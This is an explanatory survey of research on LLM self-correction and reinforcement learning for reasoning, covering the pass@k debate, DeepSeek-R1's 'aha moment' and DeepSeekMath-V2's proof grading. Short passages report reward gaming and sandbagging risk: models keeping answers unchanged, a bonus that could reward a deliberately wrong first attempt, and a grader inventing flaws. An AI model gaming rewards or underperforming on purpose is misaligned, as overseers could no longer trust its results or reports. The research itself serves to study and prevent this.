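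GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The test used 200 questions, so the total drop was 13 questions. GPT-3.5 barely changed on GSM8K, but on CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it to switch to one of them.

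Earlier studies had reported improvements, and Huang and colleagues explain why. Some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Another study had several copies of a model debate each other, but the debate scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. In a third case, the first prompt had left out instructions that the revision prompt included. When Huang and colleagues put all the instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after revising.

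### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a model directly to self-correct. They had it solve each problem twice. Before the second attempt, they told it in the prompt that the first might contain an error, but not whether it did.

Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections didn't work well. The model learned to fix mistakes like those in its training examples, but after training it made different ones. Some versions also learned to leave their answers almost unchanged, including one that didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right answers wrong.

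Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same weakness. A model can earn the full reward by improving on a poor first attempt, or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. These strategies work equally well on the training questions, and the model learned the second strategy. Both attempts got better, but the difference between them didn't grow.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. At first, the reward depends on the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The model therefore has to learn to improve on them. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of

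$$\alpha(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\alpha = 2$, fixing a wrong answer earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and spoiling a right answer earns −1. In principle, this could teach a model to get its first attempt wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, because first attempts also improved.

The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

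| Model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave correct answers unchanged. After training, the model fixed only slightly more wrong answers than before, although it had fewer to fix. Its final answers scored 11.8 points higher than the original model's first attempts, with 7.4 points coming from better first attempts and 4.4 from correction.

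Revising solutions also raised accuracy more than spending the same computation on extra ones. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over all 32 raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

### Crediting each attempt

Later work has looked more closely at which attempt should get the credit. In *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026), a model may try a problem several times, and an outside verifier checks each attempt and gives the model the result. The model still has to learn how to use a failed attempt, but this isn't self-correction in the strict sense, because it doesn't have to detect its own mistake.

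If the model fails once and then succeeds, a single reward for the whole rollout also reinforces the failed attempt. Rewarding each attempt separately avoids this, but training then concentrates on the first attempt as the model improves, because fewer rollouts reach a second.

The researchers therefore weight each attempt by the estimated chance that all the later ones would fail. Suppose there are two attempts and the second succeeds 80% of the time. The first gets a weight of 0.2, because getting it right would change the final result only one time in five. The last attempt always has a weight of 1.

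On MATH, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved the most problems within two attempts when it trained with these weights, mainly because its second attempts were better. The researchers trained only once with each method on MATH, but they saw the same pattern on small mazes, where they repeated the experiment five times. Together with SCoRe, these results suggest that a model learns correction best when the reward separates correction from getting the answer right the first time.

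Asking a weak model to reconsider its answers can also help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Reconsidering fixed 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500, whereas a fresh sample would have fixed and spoiled about equally many. But the model fixed only about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that started above 50% would have lost accuracy, so the result doesn't contradict the failures of 2023.

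### How a reward for answers teaches checking

Training strengthens any habit that is more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, so R1-Zero learned to check its work although the verifier did not evaluate the checks. Training can only strengthen checking in this way if checks correct some wrong answers, which they can't do on questions the model already gets right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems of different difficulty. Problems of medium difficulty gave the largest gains, and combining them with easy ones worked better than using the whole dataset. Easy problems strengthened patterns of internal activity associated with direct answers and basic calculation, and weakened those associated with deliberation.

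Very hard problems can teach bad habits. For one geometry problem that required several steps of reasoning about angles, the model wrote only the answer, 40, and received the full reward. A lucky guess like this gets a large advantage because the other answers in its group are wrong. When the researchers trained a model on one very hard problem at a time, some runs improved its results on other problems, while other runs made them much worse.

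The SCoRe results show that rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee self-correction either, because a model may learn to avoid the mistakes instead. Correction is more likely to develop on problems that the model can solve, but usually not on its first try.

### Four habits and two small models

Reinforcement learning can strengthen checking only if the model already checks sometimes. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started out poor at Countdown. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

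The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses:

- Verification is checking a result, as in "Let's verify this result by...".
- Backtracking is giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate target before working on it.
- Backward chaining is working from the goal towards the starting numbers. To reach 75, for example, one might look for a number that divides it.

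Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking. This is only a correlation, since the models also differ in their pretraining. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, a step they call priming. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama did about as well as Qwen.

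Priming worked just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so Llama needed to try things and check them, not copy correct solutions. Training could then reward the attempts that succeeded. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone don't explain the gain.

During reinforcement learning, backtracking and verification became more common in the model primed with all four habits, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. This may be specific to Countdown, where guessing and checking works well. The experiment covers only one game and two small models, but it is good evidence that a base model's habits affect how much it can learn from rewards.

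Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing most of its checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Instead, it listed one attempt after another until it found one that worked. It was still searching, so counting written checks can underestimate how much a model searches.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's most famous example of self-correction comes from a partly trained version of R1-Zero. The model was solving $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ and had squared both sides when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the start. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned, marked by a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait".

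DeepSeek's own counts only partly support a sudden change. Ten words that DeepSeek chose as signs of reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "but", became five to seven times as common over the run, but the increase was gradual. Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so some of the increase may reflect longer text. By contrast, the word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the later part of the spike.

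The base model could also produce such passages before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the paper that proposed Dr. GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH problems. Some of its responses contained "Aha!", and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its responses with more reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

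The clearest evidence about the word itself comes from Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, who traced "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that almost never used it. Accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word remained nearly absent. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The base model's score was low partly because of the prompt format.)

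The word "wait" usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of its training, it appeared at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and about 4 times per thousand after mid-training on data that included chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7 per thousand.

R1-Zero probably followed a similar course, since its base model already used the word occasionally. Reinforcement learning made reflection more common and accuracy rose greatly, but the habit didn't appear in a single moment. The wording isn't essential either, since the model in a smaller reproduction of R1's training learned complex self-correction without ever writing that it had an "aha moment" (*Understanding Aha Moments*, 2025).

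### Do changes of mind raise accuracy?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also measured what happens when a model changes its approach without a request to do so. They trained small models with GRPO and had GPT-4o label the chains of thought in which the approach changed. In 320,000 responses to MATH problems from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened only 2.6% of the time. About 14% of those responses were right, compared with 33% of the others.

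Much of that gap arises because models change course more often on hard problems, just as they write longer chains on them. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the gap shrank to between 6 and 8 points. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because models may change course mainly in chains that have already gone wrong.

This is also a weak test of a model like R1-Zero, because training raised the small model's accuracy only from 31% to 35%. The small model may never have learned to change its approach effectively. The study does show that a "wait" in the text doesn't guarantee a better answer.

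Kou and colleagues ran a more controlled test by deciding for themselves whether there was a mistake to find. They gave a model the beginning of a correct solution, and a copy with one arithmetic error added. Then they recorded whether it wrote "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar word within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at distinguishing the two cases. It also made the model readier to write these words in general, including when nothing was wrong. (Whether a written check is what actually changes the answer is a separate question.)

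### Search written as text and search by a program

A reasoning model can search for a solution within a single chain of thought by trying one approach, writing that it has failed, and starting another. It can use information from its earlier attempts, but the model must also determine when to abandon an approach, and nothing prevents it from repeating one that has already failed.

In tree search, an outside program makes these decisions using a verifier's scores. The program can return to an earlier point and continue from there without the failed attempt in the model's input.

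DeepSeek tried to train a model with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero used. The search repeatedly chooses a promising branch, extends it and uses the result to update its estimates for the steps that led there. DeepSeek's model tagged its reasoning steps so that the search could treat each one as a move, and a value model guided the search. DeepSeek trained both models on the solutions the search found, and planned to repeat this until both became strong.

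*DeepSeek-R1* gives two main reasons for dropping the method:

- There are far too many possible continuations. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000. DeepSeek limited how far the program could extend each branch, but then the search could get stuck on a mediocre solution.
- The value model guides every step, and it is hard to train one that judges small steps accurately. AlphaZero's improvement depended on a value model that kept getting better, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce this with text.

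DeepSeek still thinks tree search can help when a finished model answers questions, if a good value model already exists. R1's own search could be better, because R1 can get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, R1 solved 79.8% of problems with one sample, but at least one of 64 samples was correct for 90.0% of the problems.

Other researchers have put tree search back into training. *DeepSearch* (2025) treats each block of 256 tokens as one move, so a solution of 16,384 tokens has at most 64 moves. In its tests, longer blocks made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find. Even with fewer moves, the program still needs a way to choose which branches to extend.

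### Training a model to grade its own proofs

A proof has no final answer to match, so DeepSeekMath-V2 gets its reward from a trained grader and then learns to grade proofs itself.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of proofs written by an earlier model. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a grader to list a proof's flaws and score it. The grader's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematician's.

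A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the flaws it listed didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, which it calls a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. Multiplying the original reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the first grader's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier, without making its proof scores less accurate.

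The proof writer has to produce a proof and an assessment of it. If both are in the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its assessment. Taking $m$ as 1, the rewards are:

| Proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ($s = 1$) | 1 | 1.00 |
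| Complete ($s = 1$) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor gaps ($s = 0.5$) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps ($s = 0.5$) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Flawed ($s = 0$) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed ($s = 0$) | 1 | 0 |

This model always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix as many flaws as possible before finishing. Unlike R1-Zero, it receives a reward directly for checking.

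As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader needs new examples. DeepSeek had the grader assess each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any flaws it reported. This works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws in any assessment, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks, although a flawed proof would still receive a 1 if every assessment missed the flaw.

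For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined self-verification with a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and assessed each proof 64 times. A program then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its assessments, and had the model write an improved proof for every pair. The program repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. The model could therefore write as many as 8,256 proofs for one problem.

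With this method, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold level on China's 2024 national olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already announced in July 2025 that their models had solved five of the six international olympiad problems, also with proofs in ordinary language.

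Shao and colleagues report that every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 assessments, which suggests that the model judged proofs reliably at contest level. By late 2026, AI systems had moved on to open research problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. A computer has checked the Navier–Stokes proof, so it shows how far AI can get in mathematics, but it is little evidence of how reliably a trained grader would judge research proofs that no formal checker has verified.

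## Does the training create new ability or make existing ability reliable?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, so it might only make the model succeed more often at tasks its base model could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues defend this sceptical view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The paper won a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS that year, and many later studies respond to it.

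### The sceptical argument

The argument goes like this:

1. The model writes its own rollouts, so training can reinforce only solutions that it already samples.
2. The trained model does better with one sample per problem, but the base model catches up or overtakes it when both get tens or hundreds.
3. The trained model solves almost no problems that the base model can't also solve with enough samples.
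4. Training therefore sharpens an old ability. It makes some correct solutions more likely, adds no new ones and loses some rare ones.

Yue and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used six mathematics benchmarks and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

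In another experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and 500 MATH problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
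| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 with almost no loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

The base model doesn't always score higher at large k. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, all six trained versions scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model on MATH at pass@256. These differences are tiny and the scores are close to 100%, so the MATH results don't favour either side.

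The overlap between the problems solved before and after training is better evidence for the sceptics. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were under the base model. The solutions were among the most predictable, which suggests that the base model could have written them. But this measure averages over tokens. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99, the solution scores as highly predictable, yet the model would write that exact text only about once in 23,000 attempts.

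Distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the range of problems the model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples. Repeated sampling can therefore detect such an expansion when there is one.

### How a model can improve and narrow at once

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is $1 - 0.95^{256}$, or almost 100%. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 is now 54% and its pass@256 is 60%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 18 samples per problem.

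The trained model is more than ten times as good as the base model at giving a single answer, but the base model is better if you can draw 256 samples and have a perfect verifier to pick out a correct one.

Training can raise pass@1 without lowering pass@256. If it had instead raised the success rate to 54% on all ten problems, pass@1 would be the same and pass@256 would still be almost 100%. The curves cross because the model stopped solving four problems while improving on the other six.

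The total can also fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. If the trained model solves one problem that the base model never solved, but fails on three that the base model sometimes solved, pass@256 goes down.

### Lucky guesses and tiny probabilities

Guessing can inflate pass@k. A model that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

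To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that it could occasionally answer correctly without reasoning, which left 18. They then read the correct responses to the hardest ones, where a model was right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved seven of these. Five had at least one valid chain of thought, one had none, and one was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four of them with a valid chain. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had a valid chain for 24 of the 25 it solved. Results were similar on code, where it is also hard to pass a set of unit tests by luck. Guessing therefore explains some of the base model's success but probably not most of it, though the AIME check covers only a few problems.

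Very small chances of success pose another problem for the sceptics. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of one success. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 3 billion tokens for one problem, and it would be odd to say that this model can already solve it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution too, and they base their argument on the base model succeeding within 128 or 1,024 samples.

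That is a reasonable threshold for research, but it is far below what practical use requires. A model that succeeds nine times in ten can do a job that one that succeeds only once in 500 can't.

### Solutions that the model stops starting

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where variety disappears. They used Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiments on checking, because a program can list every valid solution. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two valid solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

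They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model with PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles. The last column shows the average share of a puzzle's valid solutions that the model found in 320 samples.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

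Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The final model beats the base model at 256 samples but does much worse than the version from step 50. Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses were in a valid format, so some of the early improvement probably came from learning the format.

The trained model could still finish some of the missing solutions but rarely started them. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation of an opening that it rarely used, such as "4 ×", its success rate with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Mixing some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. A trained model may therefore still be able to solve a problem that it no longer solves in 256 samples.

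The first calculation also became less varied in Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. But on those longer problems, the models had trouble both starting and completing the neglected approaches.

### Training on problems that are already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training is bound to lower pass@256, even when the model is learning something new. Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a problem and one is correct. If its true success rate is 1 in 8, its pass@256 is already

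$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1.$$

Further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but has no room to improve pass@256. It can still make the model settle on a few favourite solutions. (The calculation treats each problem separately, whereas practice on one may help with another.)

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model solved 64.3% of the training problems in at least seven out of eight attempts.

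They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. The new successes could partly be luck. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has about a 77% chance of failing all 256 samples and a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, without learning anything.

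A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two benchmarks. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, so they used a rule that makes every wrong response less probable, which steers the model away from its usual mistakes and leaves more probability for other approaches.

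Their full method, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19, while GRPO, the standard method, lowered it to 46.7%. The full method barely beat the base model on two of the other three benchmarks and matched it on the third. But GRPO lowered pass@256 on all four, so at least some of the narrowing comes from how developers train models rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

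### Much longer training

Yue and colleagues' table covers only 450 steps, and new abilities may take longer to appear. NVIDIA tested this idea with ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). The company's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by distillation from R1. The model trained on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, for roughly 16,000 processor-hours.

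To stop the model from settling on a few kinds of response, NVIDIA sampled at a high temperature, raised the upper clipping limit and kept a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. Whenever progress stalled, it replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

The large gain on puzzles fits the idea that training adds most where the starting model has had the least practice. But the puzzles require answers inside particular tags, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. Pass@1 also can't show whether the starting model would have solved the same problems with more samples.

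NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* credits ProRL with expanding what models can solve. But it reports that the gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and that the model stopped improving or even got worse as training continued.

### Building new methods from old steps

Nobody knows exactly what is in a Qwen model's pretraining data, so it is hard to say whether a method is new to the model. Two groups avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on artificial tasks.

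*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies a model trained on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model was pretrained only on single steps like these. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the step-by-step solutions to the harder problems. The reward depended on the final letter and the format of the steps.

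The model learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 updates and more common than single steps after around 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the change. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 samples, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 samples.

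Imitating correct rollouts worked less well. The model improved faster at first, then stalled. A correct rollout can contain an invalid shortcut, and imitation trains the model to copy it. GRPO also compares correct rollouts with failed ones, so it discourages shortcuts that are more common in failures.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce methods that were not in the pretraining data. But the token limit made the problems hard, and the pretrained model might have solved more of them with a higher limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B learned valid shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. After training, it needed only 16 samples to find short solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 samples before, and it could apply the shortcuts to new variables.

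Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, asked when such gains appear. (Xiang Yue was not involved in the sceptical paper.) They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted a response as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

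Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of the lengths used in pretraining, as the sceptics would predict. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Those training problems were slightly too hard for the pretrained model, though it could solve some of them with many samples. Training problems that were much harder or already familiar didn't give the same benefit.

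Pretraining also had to include some simple examples of a new setting before reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to it. The researchers kept the same kind of arithmetic but changed the setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple examples in the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the transfer failed. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations. Mid-training on problems near the limit of the model's ability also helped. When it came before reinforcement learning, the model scored 10.8% higher on the hardest problems than with reinforcement learning alone, for the same total computation.

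These results could reconcile the two sides. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble material that base models have seen in large amounts, so reinforcement learning mostly makes the models' answers to them more reliable. Training can add more new ability on tasks where the model knows the basic steps but has had little practice combining them.

### A few examples from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aimed training at this region in five models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. Each model went through three rounds of the following steps:

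1. The researchers drew up to 256 samples per problem to find out which ones the model solved easily, rarely or not at all.
2. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, half of them rarely solved and half just out of reach.
3. They trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 on two AIME exams and 500 MATH problems by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, a base model failed a problem in all 256 samples in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved the problem in 226 of these cases, but in 38 other cases they failed a problem that they had previously solved.

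The result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from a later version of R1, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME at pass@1. DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 28.9% on the same exam. A tight token limit or a strict answer format could explain the low scores, in which case some of the gain would come from learning to answer within the test's rules.

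### What released models gained

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested for this effect in 20 released models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each had gone through reinforcement learning from a model that already wrote long chains of thought. Yang drew eight samples per problem and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the token limit more often.
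- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often after finishing.
- Reach is the part from problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same thing in reverse.

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. If the training created no new ability, finishing more responses accounts for 18 of the 24 points gained (0.3 × 0.6), and greater reliability accounts for the other 6 (0.6 × 0.1).

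With token limits of 4,000 and 8,000, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Comparing models at a tight limit can therefore make one that writes less appear to reason better. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model nearly always finished within the limit used in training. Reliability on physics problems rose in all 16, by an average of about 3 points. Reach contributed at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

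Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only five of these successes remained after the starting model got more samples and someone read the answers. The starting models also solved some problems that the trained models did not, and they had slightly more of these successes than the trained models did.

In a random sample of solutions, Yang confirmed ten steps that appeared in the trained model's correct solution but not in the starting model's failed attempt. Nine of them also appeared in other attempts by the starting model, so it could already produce those steps but didn't do so consistently.

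The longest training, ProRL v2's 3,000 steps, made little difference by this measure. Its gain on physics came almost entirely from finishing more often within 8,000 tokens. But the definition of reach is strict. If the starting model never solved a problem but ran out of tokens even once, Yang counted any gain on it as finishing or reliability. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, but leave the others at about 2 points or less. ProRL v2 also accounted for two of the five successes that held up.

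The study provides strong evidence about ordinary training of models that already reason, but weaker evidence about training from a base model. Reinforcement learning for most of the 20 models included little or no physics, so the physics results mainly show how well their training transferred.

### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out existing habits, the reward may not even need to be accurate. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH score by about 21 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24, compared with 29 for accurate rewards. The same random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

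A random reward favours no particular answer, so the improvement must have come from something else in the training. Shao's team traced it to clipping, which tends to favour tokens the model was already likely to produce. For this model, those included tokens used to reason in computer code, which was associated with correct answers.

Learning the answer format may also contribute to the gains. Models in these experiments usually have to put the final answer in a box. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any box in it contained the right answer, the base model's score rose on every benchmark. They therefore attribute part of the gain from short training runs to better instruction following.

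Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH question, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word. If the model has also memorized the answers, almost any training that makes it give its most likely response more often could raise its score. Wu's team found that only accurate rewards helped consistently on newly generated arithmetic problems.

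Contamination can't explain every gain from accurate rewards. Yang's tests included 276 recent contest problems, some published after all of the models were released. Reliability on these problems rose by about 8 points where the starting models usually finished their answers. But many of the studies in this dispute use Qwen models, so a higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything. A control run with random rewards would help show whether it did.

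### What counts as a new ability

The two sides often use "new ability" to mean different things:

- It can mean succeeding reliably at something the base model does only occasionally. Both sides agree that reinforcement learning achieves this.
- It can mean solving a problem in a few samples that the base model failed in hundreds. The experiments with artificial tasks show that this is possible, and Yang's results suggest that it was rare in ordinary training of released models.
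- It can mean using a method that was absent from pretraining, even if each step is familiar. Abdulsalam and colleagues observed this directly, but nobody can easily check it in a model with unknown pretraining data.
- It can mean producing something to which the base model gives zero probability. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so no training could meet this standard.

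The claim that every solution already exists in the base model is therefore trivial unless it is limited to a particular number of samples. A person who can add and multiply single digits can already do every step of long multiplication, but most people would say that learning to combine the steps is learning something new.

### From small open models to frontier training

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the most carefully controlled experiments used far smaller ones. R1-Zero was about 20 times as large as the biggest of them. Leading companies now use much more computation, more varied tasks and agents that get feedback from their tools. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggested that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

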